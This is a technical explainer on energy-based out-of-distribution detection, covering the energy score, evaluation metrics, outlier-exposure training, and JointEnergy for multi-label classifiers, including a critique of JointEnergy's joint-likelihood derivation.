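# Energy-based novelty scores for multi-label, graph, segmentation and text models

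## The energy score for a single-label classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a photograph of a house number as one of those ten, possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and decides whether to accept the input or pass it to a person or a fallback procedure.

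Several neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them mostly by what the training data contain. Novelty detection starts from a clean training set that forms one normal class. Anomaly detection allows for unfiltered training data, which may already contain a few anomalies. In open-set recognition, the model learns some classes of a dataset and at test time must classify inputs from those classes and reject inputs from the rest. OOD detection involves the same two tasks, but the inputs to reject usually come from a different dataset.

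Most OOD detectors reduce each input to a single number and compare it with a threshold. A detector that uses the energy score accepts an input if its energy is below the threshold and rejects it otherwise. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the score, chooses the threshold from ID data alone, at a level that accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. Using only ID data matters because nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will be.

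### Scores from the logits

A classifier for $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw outputs, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of these $K$ values. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), treating a low MSP as a sign of novelty. The score has two well-known weaknesses. Neural networks can produce very high softmax confidence for inputs far from anything in training. Conversely, when a classifier has hundreds of similar classes, a familiar object may get a low MSP because the classifier spreads its probability over several of them, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution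 Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). They propose using the max logit instead, which is the largest $f_y(x)$ before softmax.

The energy score also works on the raw logits, but it uses all of them. Its formula comes from energy-based models, which give every configuration a number called its energy and make low-energy configurations more probable. For an input $x$ and a label $y$, the Boltzmann form (also called the Gibbs distribution) is

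$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-E(x,y')/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how sharply differences in energy become differences in probability. Softmax with the same temperature has the same shape, with $f_y(x)$ standing where the Boltzmann form has $-E(x,y)$. Liu and colleagues therefore set $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$. In physics the Helmholtz free energy is $-T$ times the logarithm of the denominator, and the same definition here gives

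$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The rest of the literature calls this quantity the energy. Computing it takes one forward pass through a trained classifier and no retraining. The two formulas would also match with $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)+c(x)$ for any function $c$ of the input, because the extra term cancels between numerator and denominator, so setting $c(x)$ to zero is a convention.

If a three-class classifier gives two inputs the logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3), every logit of the second input is 3 lower, so all its exponentials are smaller by the same factor. Softmax divides that factor out, and both inputs get probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Their energies at $T=1$ differ because energy keeps the overall level of the logits. The first has energy $-\log(e^5+e^1+e^0)\approx-5.02$, and the second about −2.02. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log of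 the softmax probability of the correct class, so it does not directly constrain this level. If the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.025 for both inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) had already described how shifting all the logits equally leaves an ordinary classifier's predictions unchanged but changes the density derived from the logits. So when energy does separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in an ordinary classifier, this is an empirical regularity of trained networks that cross-entropy does not guarantee.

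The energy is closely related to both older scores. At $T=1$, the negated energy lies between the max logit and the max logit plus $\log K$, so the two differ by at most 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. As $T$ falls towards zero, the energy approaches minus the max logit. As $T$ grows large, it approaches minus the average of the logits, apart from a constant, and the few high logits no longer count more than the rest. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that detection got worse as $T$ rose, which is why nearly everyone leaves it at 1.

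At $T=1$, energy and MSP are related exactly by $\log \mathrm{MSP}(x)=E(x)+\max_y f_y(x)$. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher max logit, so the two terms partly cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a house number from the SVHN dataset 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

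Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. At $T=1$ one can define a probability density over inputs by $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$, and then

$$\log p(x)=-E(x)-\log Z$$

The normalising constant $Z$ is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by this density. The logits define the density, but it may not resemble the distribution of the training data, because cross-entropy training does not fit it to that data.

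Gursoy and Mansard (2026) observe in *TriScore* that the logits of a trained classifier can carry persistent offsets between classes, so some classes get systematically larger logits across ID data, whatever the evidence in a particular image. Raw energy mixes this class-level bias with evidence about the input. To correct for it, they average the logit vector over an ID calibration set of at most 5,000 images, subtract that average from the logits of each new input, and apply the usual log-sum-exp to the result. This centred energy is one of three signals in *TriScore*. The other two measure how close the prediction is to flipping and how stable it stays under mild image changes. They do not recommend centred energy on its own as a replacement for plain energy.

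### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

Three metrics recur throughout this literature, and one of them can change drastically with a choice that is easy to miss.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD case is scored as more novel than a random ID case. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and swapping the positive and negative classes while reversing the score does not change the AUROC.

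Average precision (AP, which many papers write as AUPR) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. A random detector's AP equals the proportion of positives in the test set, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) explains, so an AP of 60% is impressive if positives are rare and poor if they make up most of the data. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so it can make a detector look better than it is when positives are rare, since even a false positive rate of 2% may then produce more false alarms than correct detections.

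FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector identifies 95% of the positives. The choice of positive class matters most for this metric. Liang, Li and Srikant, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), and Liu and colleagues treat ID images as positives. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Gursoy and Mansard treat OOD inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it detects 95% of OOD inputs.

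FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether ID or OOD images are the positives. Suppose that 90 of 100 ID images have lower energy than every OOD image, and the other 10 have higher energy than every OOD image. AUROC is 90% under either choice. If OOD images are the positives, FPR95 is 10%, because a threshold that catches 95% of them also flags the 10 high-energy ID images. If ID images are the positives, FPR95 is 100%, because the threshold has to rise above the energy of every OOD image to accept 95 ID images.

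AP also changes with the choice of positive class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD images as positives and tests with one of them for every five ID images. It reports an AUROC of 89.3% and an AP of 59.2% for MSP on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues count ID images as positives and report an AUROC of 90.90% and an AP of 97.92% for the same score and training set. The test sets are not identical, but the similar AUROCs suggest that the detectors are about equally good.

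Researchers on multi-label classifiers and graphs often treat ID cases as positives, while those on segmentation usually treat anomalous pixels as positives, which are rare. In BDD-Anomaly, a set of street scenes from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, anomalous regions fill 0.83% of the image on average, so random guessing would give an AP of under 1%.

### How well the plain score works

In the original experiments, Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on a WideResNet, a convolutional image network, using six OOD test sets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The other metrics hardly changed, with AUROC rising from 90.90% to 91.88% and AP falling from 97.92% to 97.83%. AUROC fell on two of the six sets, most clearly on photographs of textures (88.50% to 85.22%). The improvement is therefore real but largely at one operating point.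 With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, still a very high miss rate, and AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, had a considerably better FPR95 there, at 54.04%. It needs more set-up, including some tuning, and the case for energy in that comparison was partly convenience.

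The max logit has a similar record. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found almost no difference from MSP on CIFAR-10 (90.22% AUROC against 90.08%), but on Places365, which contains photographs of scenes in 365 categories, average AUROC rose from 76.0% with MSP to 85.8% with the max logit. Much of that gain came from synthetic images of blobs and from textures. On real scenes from categories outside the training set, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

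More recent results complicate the ranking. Gursoy and Mansard tested all three scores on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), all trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes. The AUROC figures below are averages over OOD datasets, some similar to ImageNet and others less so.

| Classifier | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
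|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.63% | 83.02% | 82.68% |
| RegNet | 87.13% | 91.86% | 92.09% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.78% | 75.92% | 70.70% |
| Swin-T | 81.53% | 80.23% | 77.27% |

Energy beats MSP on both convolutional networks but loses on both transformers, by nine points on ViT-B/16. On average across the four, MSP is ahead by about a point and a half. This is probably because cross-entropy does not fix the overall level of the logits, which settles differently in the two families, but four classifiers are too few to establish that. The common claim that energy improves on MSP with no drawback needs checking for each architecture.

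The evidence supports the energy score better than it supports the density argument behind it. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier so that its log-sum-exp would fit the density of CIFAR-10 images, using a sampling procedure that they say makes training less stable. The resulting density detected SVHN images with an AUROC of only 0.67, while the same network's MSP reached 0.89. Liu and colleagues got 0.91 from the energy of an ordinary classifier that was not trained as a density model. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, likewise found that plain energy-based density models did not inherently beat other density estimators on most of the tabular and image datasets he tried. The energy of a standard classifier is probably useful for some reason other than approximating the data density well, so the derivation is better read as motivation for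 a heuristic.

### Training with outliers

If cross-entropy does not fix the level of the energy, an added loss can set it. The general idea, outlier exposure, comes from the 2018 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. The model trains on the labelled ID data and on an auxiliary set of examples known to be OOD, with an extra loss term on the auxiliary examples. The auxiliary set does not overlap with the OOD test data, so the hope is that what the model learns from some outliers carries over to others.

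For a classifier that uses MSP, the extra term is the cross-entropy between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all classes when given an outlier. This cut FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, with OOD images as positives. The outliers have to be varied. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Training with real photographs generalised surprisingly well. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural images as outliers could also detect emojis.

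A uniform softmax still says nothing about the level. Logits of (0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10) satisfy the uniform target equally well, yet their energies are about −1.1 and −11.1. Liu and colleagues therefore put the penalty on the energy itself. Their full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{energy}}$$

with the energy margin loss

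$$L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{in}}$ is the labelled training data, $D_{\text{out}}$ the auxiliary outliers, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The loss penalizes ID examples with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. The penalty is the squared distance between the example's energy and the margin. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1, and the best margins for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}}=-23$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$.

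Suppose the two earlier images, with energies of −11.19 (ID) and −7.11 (OOD), are training examples. The ID image is 11.81 above its margin, so its penalty is about 139. The OOD image is 2.11 below its margin, so its penalty is about 4.5. Most of the initial penalty therefore comes from the ID data, whose logits have to grow considerably. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between ID and OOD energies. The difference could stabilize, but the energies themselves drifted, as expected, because shifting all the energies equally leaves the difference unchanged. Two separate margins limit this drift by constraining the ID and OOD energies individually.

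Ten epochs of fine-tuning, which took around six minutes on one GPU, lowered the energy score's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.01% to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for outlier exposure with the uniform target. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning lowered it from 73.60% to 47.55%, compared with 58.10% for outlier exposure. Classification error barely changed. These results are strong, but each figure rests on a single fine-tuning run with one random seed. The outliers also came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection so broad that few users in a specialised field could assemble an equivalent. The benefit was uneven as well. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned model accepted 64.83% of the resized scenes in the LSUN-Resize test set as in-distribution, while the Mahalanobis score, with no outlier training, accepted 21.23%.

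The loss requires only a differentiable energy and some outliers, and its use extends well beyond small photographs. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) applies it to models that process source code, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to classify plant diseases.

### Choices outside the single-label setting

In a single-label image classifier, all $K$ logits belong to one softmax and enter one sum, and the novelty decision applies to the whole image. Defining an energy for another kind of model requires a choice on each of these three points.

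The choice of logits comes first because the sum in the energy is the denominator of a softmax, and some models have no such denominator. A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes/no prediction for each label, so each label gets its own energy. A language model has a softmax, but it is over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than document categories.

A model that produces many local energies needs a rule for combining them. The rule can add them up, average them, take the most extreme, or adjust each one using its neighbours, as with linked nodes in a graph. None of these rules follows from the Boltzmann derivation, which covers one input with one set of competing classes, so each adds its own assumption about how novelty is distributed.

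Detectors also differ in the unit they score, such as a whole image or a single pixel. If a street scene is ordinary except for a sofa in the road, a score for the whole image can easily miss the sofa that a score for each pixel would catch. The unit also determines what counts as one positive case in AUROC, AP and FPR95, so 90% AUROC over images is not comparable to 90% over pixels.

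## Summing energies over labels in multi-label classifiers

A multi-label classifier can give one input several labels, or none. A photograph of a street may contain a person, a dog and a car, and a chest X-ray may show more than one abnormality. In the usual design, one network turns the image into a feature vector $h(x)$, and each of the $K$ labels has its own weight vector $w_i$, which produces one logit from the shared features:

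$$f_i(x)=h(x)\cdot w_i$$

The sigmoid function then turns each logit into the probability that the label applies:

$$p(y_i=1\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{1+e^{f_i(x)}}$$

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. The $K$ probabilities need not sum to one because each label is a separate yes/no decision, so a high probability for "dog" doesn't require a low one for "car".

Researchers in this setting count an input as OOD only if none of the $K$ labels applies to it. If a classifier has a label for dogs but not for kangaroos, a photograph of a dog beside a kangaroo is in-distribution. The detector therefore has to determine whether any label applies to the image, and does not need to flag unknown objects that appear beside known ones.

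### Why one softmax sum does not fit

A multi-label classifier has a separate denominator, $1+e^{f_i(x)}$, for each of its $K$ labels, so it has no single softmax denominator to use as the sum in the energy formula.

One can still compute the log-sum-exp of the $K$ logits, but the result is unrelated to the model's output probabilities. It also pools evidence from several labels poorly. A second label as strong as the first raises the log-sum-exp by only $\log 2$, about 0.69, whether the two logits are 2 or 20. The score therefore stays close to the max logit and barely reflects the second familiar object in the image.

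Softmax probabilities do worse because they must sum to 1 across the labels. If a dog and a person are equally clear in a photograph, neither can get more than 50%, so a familiar image looks uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues, who set up the first OOD test for multi-label classifiers, found that applying a softmax to the logits to compute MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a large set of everyday scenes. Their max logit score needs no softmax, and later work has mostly used it as the baseline.

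Energy suits multi-label classifiers better than softmax classifiers in one respect, because training constrains the overall level of their logits, at least on ID data. Adding 3 to every logit of a multi-label classifier changes every probability and therefore the training loss, whereas the same shift leaves a softmax classifier's cross-entropy unchanged. Training does not directly constrain the logits of inputs unlike the training set.

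### Label-wise energy and JointEnergy

Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, start from the fact that a sigmoid is a softmax over two options. "Present" has the logit $f_i(x)$ and "absent" has the logit 0. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy*, write the step out:

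$$p(y_i=1\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{0}+e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The energy formula from the single-label case, applied to these two logits at $T=1$, gives the label-wise energy:

$$E_i(x)=-\log\big(e^{0}+e^{f_i(x)}\big)=-\log\big(1+e^{f_i(x)}\big)$$

This value is always negative. It is close to $-f_i(x)$ when the logit is strongly positive (the label clearly applies) and close to zero when the logit is strongly negative (the label clearly does not apply), so labels that clearly do not apply add almost nothing to the sum. Logits of −4, 0, 2 and 8 give label-wise energies of about −0.02, −0.69, −2.13 and −8.00.

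JointEnergy negates the label-wise energies and adds them up:

$$E_{\text{joint}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}-E_i(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\big(1+e^{f_i(x)}\big)$$

Unlike energy, a higher JointEnergy score means a more familiar input, so the detector accepts images above its threshold. Like the single-label score, it needs no retraining, and there is nothing to tune. Wang and colleagues also interpret the sum in terms of joint likelihood. This interpretation requires the labels to be conditionally independent given the image, but the score can be computed even if they are not.

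The JointEnergy threshold does not transfer from one classifier to another. Each label adds a small positive amount to the score even when the label is absent, so the score tends to be higher for a model with 80 labels than for one with 20.

### An example with four labels

Suppose a classifier has the labels dog, person, car and boat. A photograph of someone walking a dog gets the logits (2, 1.5, −4, −4). A photograph of a raccoon, which is not among the labels but looks rather like a dog, gets (2.5, −4, −4, −4).

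For the dog walker, the four terms of JointEnergy are about 2.13, 1.70, 0.02 and 0.02, for a total of 3.86. For the raccoon, one term is about 2.58 and the other three are about 0.02 each, for a total of 2.63. The other ways of scoring the same logits compare as follows. In every row, a higher value means a more familiar input.

| Score | Dog walker (ID) | Raccoon (OOD) | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
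| Max logit | 2.00 | 2.50 | No |
| Log-sum-exp of all four logits | 2.48 | 2.50 | No |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 1.73 | 0.98 | Yes |
| JointEnergy | 3.86 | 2.63 | Yes |

The max logit uses only the strongest label, and the raccoon's top logit is higher than the dog walker's. JointEnergy ranks the two correctly because the dog walker has a second label with a clearly positive logit.

Summing over labels would rank the two images in the wrong order if their logits were swapped. A familiar photograph with one clear object can easily produce the raccoon's logits, and an unfamiliar one can weakly resemble two known categories. The method relies on ID images having more total positive evidence than OOD images. This is plausible when most training images carry several labels, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

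### Results on three image datasets

Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of three datasets. MS-COCO has 80 categories of common objects, PASCAL-VOC has 20, and NUS-WIDE has 81 labels, some of them broad concepts such as "animal". Each classifier was a DenseNet-121 convolutional network, pre-trained on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuned with sigmoid outputs.

The OOD images came from 20 classes of ImageNet-22K. For MS-COCO and PASCAL-VOC, Hendrycks and colleagues had picked the classes, which included dolphins, raccoons, croissants and bamboo. None of them appears in ImageNet-1K, so they were not among the labels used in pre-training either. NUS-WIDE's broad labels would have covered several of these classes, so its classifier was tested on a different 20, including batteries, paperclips and newspapers.

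The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, with ID images as the positives.

| Score | MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.90% / 73.70% | 74.05% / 79.32% | 88.50% / 60.81% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.86% / 88.59% | 41.74% / 88.65% | 62.67% / 84.02% |
| Max logit | 43.53% / 89.11% | 45.06% / 89.22% | 56.46% / 83.58% |
| JointEnergy | 33.48% / 92.70% | 41.01% / 91.10% | 48.98% / 88.30% |

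JointEnergy leads on every dataset and both metrics, but the margin varies a lot. Its FPR95 is about ten points lower than the max logit's on MS-COCO but only four points lower on PASCAL-VOC, where the Mahalanobis score comes within a point of JointEnergy. The detector is still weak, since it accepts a third of the OOD images on MS-COCO and about half on NUS-WIDE.

Average precision makes NUS-WIDE look much easier than it is. JointEnergy reaches 96.40% there, its highest average precision on the three datasets, although its AUROC is its lowest. Isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector based on random splits of the data, gets an average precision of 83.32% on the same test with an AUROC of 53.12%, barely above chance. ID images are the positives and heavily outnumber the OOD images, so even random scores would get a high average precision.

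The ten-point gain on MS-COCO also depends on the network. With a ResNet-101, another convolutional network, JointEnergy lowered FPR95 by only three points, from 34.54% with the max logit to 31.51%. The gains on PASCAL-VOC (36.32% to 31.96%) and NUS-WIDE (58.05% to 50.25%) were about the same with both networks. The MS-COCO gain shrank mostly because the max logit did much better on the ResNet, while JointEnergy changed by only two points.

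### Why both the energy and the sum matter

JointEnergy replaces each logit in the max-logit baseline with a label-wise energy and replaces the maximum with a sum. Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

Taking the largest negated label-wise energy instead of the sum gave AUROCs of 89.11%, 89.22% and 83.58%, identical to those of the max logit on all three datasets. The AUROCs must match because $\log(1+e^{f})$ increases with $f$, so the label with the largest logit also has the largest negated energy, and the two scores rank any set of images in the same order.

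Summing the raw logits instead worked poorly. FPR95 on MS-COCO rose to 95.46%, roughly what random scores would give, and AUROC fell to 61.81%. An average MS-COCO training image has three of the 80 labels, so most of its logits should be negative, and in a plain sum they outweigh the few positive ones. In the four-label example, suppose the classifier is very sure that the dog walker's photograph contains no car or boat, and the logits become (2, 1.5, −6, −6). They sum to −8.5. An unfamiliar image with −2 for every label sums to −8 and so looks more familiar, although no label is likely to apply. JointEnergy gives the two images 3.83 and 0.51, because a negative logit never subtracts from the total. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found the same failure with averaged logits, which rank images exactly as summed logits do. Averaging gave an AUROC of 55.5% on MS-COCO and 47.9% on PASCAL-VOC.

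Summed probabilities are a stronger alternative to JointEnergy, since they cannot go negative either. Their FPR95 was worse than JointEnergy's on MS-COCO (45.04%) and NUS-WIDE (50.84%). On PASCAL-VOC it was better, at 38.57% against 41.01%, but their AUROC there was only 86.53%, against 91.10% for JointEnergy, so they were worse over the full range of thresholds. With the ResNet-101, JointEnergy also had the better FPR95 on PASCAL-VOC, at 31.96% against 35.97% for summed probabilities.

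Summing probabilities is probably weaker because each probability is capped at 1. Logits of 3 and 8 give nearly equal probabilities, 0.953 and 0.9997, but their negated energies are 3.05 and 8.00. A sum of probabilities is therefore close to a count of the labels that seem to be present, while JointEnergy also reflects how strong the evidence for each label is.

Summing does not always improve detection. When Wang and colleagues summed Mahalanobis scores over the labels instead of taking the best one, FPR95 got worse on all three datasets, including a rise from 46.86% to 53.43% on MS-COCO. *YolOOD* (Zolfi, Amit and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect for a classifier built from an object detector, whose label scores are bounded, like probabilities. With PASCAL-VOC as the ID data, average FPR95 was 17.43% using the highest label score and 40.11% using the sum.

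### How many labels contribute

Wang and colleagues also summed only the $k$ largest terms, which would reduce computation for a model with very many labels. The table shows FPR95 on the DenseNet. The row for one label also gives the result for the max logit, since the two scores rank images identically.

| Labels in the sum | MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.53% | 45.06% | 56.46% |
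| Average number per training image (3, 2 and 2) | 37.85% | 43.63% | 53.00% |
| 5 | 35.83% | 41.36% | 49.87% |
| 10 | 34.43% | 41.02% | 49.35% |
| All | 33.48% | 41.01% | 48.98% |

Summing over the top five labels captures most of the benefit, and going beyond ten adds little. On PASCAL-VOC and NUS-WIDE, more than half of the improvement comes from labels ranked below the cutoff in the row for the average number of labels. If JointEnergy worked only by adding up the objects that are really in the picture, the improvement should be nearly complete at that cutoff.

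Part of this must come from images that have more labels than average. The rest presumably comes from labels that do not apply but whose logits are less negative than usual, such as "chair" in a photograph of a dining table with no chairs in view. One such label contributes very little, but 77 labels with logits of −4 add about 1.4 in total, as much as one label with a logit of 1.1. So JointEnergy partly measures how many known objects an image contains and partly how much the image resembles the training data in general.

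### Tests by other groups

The original test could favour a sum because the ID images often contain several objects, while each OOD image comes from a dataset with one class per image. A score that rises with the number of recognisable objects might separate the two sets for that reason alone. Zolfi and colleagues considered this set-up oversimplified and assembled OOD images with several objects each. They drew one set from about 200 classes of Objects365, a collection of annotated scenes, and the other from NUS-WIDE, after removing the classes that overlapped with the training labels.

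JointEnergy still beat the max logit in all six comparisons, averaged over five training runs. With the Objects365 images as OOD data, FPR95 fell only slightly for two of the classifiers, from 28.91% to 27.90% for PASCAL-VOC and from 16.39% to 14.80% for MS-COCO. For a third classifier, trained on 20 other classes of Objects365, it fell from 29.95% to 23.13%. With the NUS-WIDE images, the gains ranged from 3.4 to 13.6 points. Summing therefore helps even when the test images contain several objects, though the gain can shrink to about a point when the OOD images are as crowded as the in-distribution ones. The low error rates are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because this network had been pre-trained as an object detector on MS-COCO.

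Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025), in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, reused the original three datasets and the ImageNet-22K classes, again with five training runs. Their network estimates separate evidence for and against each label, and they computed JointEnergy from the logits behind the positive evidence. Replacing the max logit with JointEnergy reduced average FPR95 from 49.27% to 38.81% on MS-COCO, from 48.30% to 41.83% on PASCAL-VOC, and from 52.07% to 46.32% on NUS-WIDE. These gains are close to those in the original DenseNet results, despite the different network and training loss. The paper's own score, which also uses the negative evidence, did better than JointEnergy by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

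Repeated training runs matter here because the differences between scores are often small. Mei and colleagues added spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch the differences between inputs, and reported that it cut JointEnergy's FPR95 on images of textures from 10.87% to 5.02%, with PASCAL-VOC as the ID data. The 10.87% came from Wang and colleagues, who had used their own ResNet-101. When Mei and colleagues trained a network themselves without spectral normalization, JointEnergy reached 6.21%. Differences in training therefore accounted for most of the apparent improvement. They lowered FPR95 by 4.7 points, whereas switching from the max logit to JointEnergy had lowered it by only 1.5 points on the same test (12.36% to 10.87%). Comparisons between scores are trustworthy only when every score uses the same trained network, as in the experiments of Wang, Zolfi and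 Aguilar and their colleagues.

Aguilar and colleagues also examined OOD images that JointEnergy wrongly accepted on MS-COCO. Most activated more than one label, although each had only one annotated object. The likely causes were animals that resemble known ones and familiar backgrounds such as sky, grass and sea. JointEnergy also wrongly rejects some in-distribution images, and *EDGE* (2024) reports that it fails when some labels are much rarer than others in the training data.

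## What the summed score measures and where it goes wrong

JointEnergy separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the max logit does, but it is hard to tell from its formula what a score of, say, 3 means. Wang and colleagues interpret the score as a joint likelihood, an interpretation that has serious problems. A much shorter derivation shows that JointEnergy estimates how likely it is that none of the known labels applies, and this reading also explains most of its failures.

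### The joint-likelihood argument

The argument begins with an assumption taken from energy-based models. For each label $i$, it sets the density of the images that have this label to

$$p(x\mid y_i=1)=\frac{e^{-E_i(x)}}{Z_i}$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the label-wise energy and $Z_i$ a normalising constant. Taking logarithms and adding up over the labels turns JointEnergy into a sum of log densities plus a constant:

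$$E_{\text{joint}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p(x\mid y_i=1)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log Z_i$$

Bayes' rule replaces each density with $p(y_i=1\mid x)\,p(x)/p(y_i=1)$. How common a label is overall does not depend on the image, so those terms join the constant:

$$E_{\text{joint}}(x)=\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}p(y_i=1\mid x)+K\log p(x)+C$$

The next assumption is that the labels are conditionally independent, which means that for a given image, learning that one label applies gives no information about the others. The product is then the probability that all $K$ labels apply at once. Using Bayes' rule once more gives

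$$E_{\text{joint}}(x)=\log p(x\mid y_1=1,\dots,y_K=1)+(K-1)\log p(x)+C'$$

The last varying term is the log density of the image, which should be higher for in-distribution data. Wang and colleagues regard the other term as the new, multi-label part of the score. They expect it to be low for OOD images, which have none of the labels, and higher for images with several labels.

### Why the argument does not hold

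The problem starts with the first equation. If we treat the two-option model behind the sigmoid as a joint model of images and labels, it gives the pair of image $x$ and "present" a weight of $e^{f_i(x)}$, and the pair of $x$ and "absent" a weight of 1. The density of images that have the label is therefore proportional to $e^{f_i(x)}$. The sum of the two weights, $1+e^{f_i(x)} = e^{-E_i(x)}$, is proportional to the density of the image whether or not the label applies.

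This error changes which score the argument supports. If the correct density, $e^{f_i(x)}$, is put into the first equation and every later step is left unchanged, the argument justifies the sum of the raw logits. That score's FPR95 on MS-COCO was about as bad as guessing.

Reading $1+e^{f_i(x)}$ as the overall density of images doesn't help much either, because each label then gives its own estimate of that density. These estimates can all be right only if they are proportional to one another across images, but a useful classifier gives one photograph a high "dog" logit and another a high "car" logit.

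The density also depends on a choice of logits that the energy derivation alone does not determine. Logits of $f_i(x)$ for "present" and 0 for "absent" give the same probabilities as logits of 0 and $-f_i(x)$, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged. With the second choice, the negated label-wise energy is $\log(1+e^{-f_i(x)})$, which is large when a label is clearly absent. Summing this over the earlier four-label example gives 8.4 for the dog walker and 12.1 for the raccoon, so the unfamiliar raccoon image would score as more familiar.

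The argument also ends oddly, with a formula that refers to an image having all $K$ labels. Several strong labels may well be a sign of a familiar image, but no ordinary image has all of them. In the earlier comparison, the dog-walker image has the logits (2, 1.5, −6, −6) and an unfamiliar image has −2 for every label. If the labels are independent, the unfamiliar image is about 46 times as likely as the dog-walker image to have all four. JointEnergy still ranks the two correctly, so the density term in the argument would have to make up the whole difference.

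In a footnote, Wang and colleagues answer the objection that real labels are not independent. They say independence is sufficient but not necessary for their results, and point out that their experiments do not impose it. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but the interpretation is still wrong, because the mistake about the density remains even if the labels are independent.

### The probability that no label applies

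Write $p_i$ for the predicted probability that label $i$ applies. The probability that it does not apply is

$$1-p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{f_i(x)}}$$

so $\log(1+e^{f_i(x)})=-\log(1-p_i)$, and the label-wise energy is simply the log probability that the label is absent. Adding up over the labels gives

$$E_{\text{joint}}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log(1-p_i)=-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)$$

If the labels are conditionally independent, this product is the probability that the image has none of the known labels. Researchers in this setting define an OOD image as one with none of those labels, so the score can be explained without a density of images.

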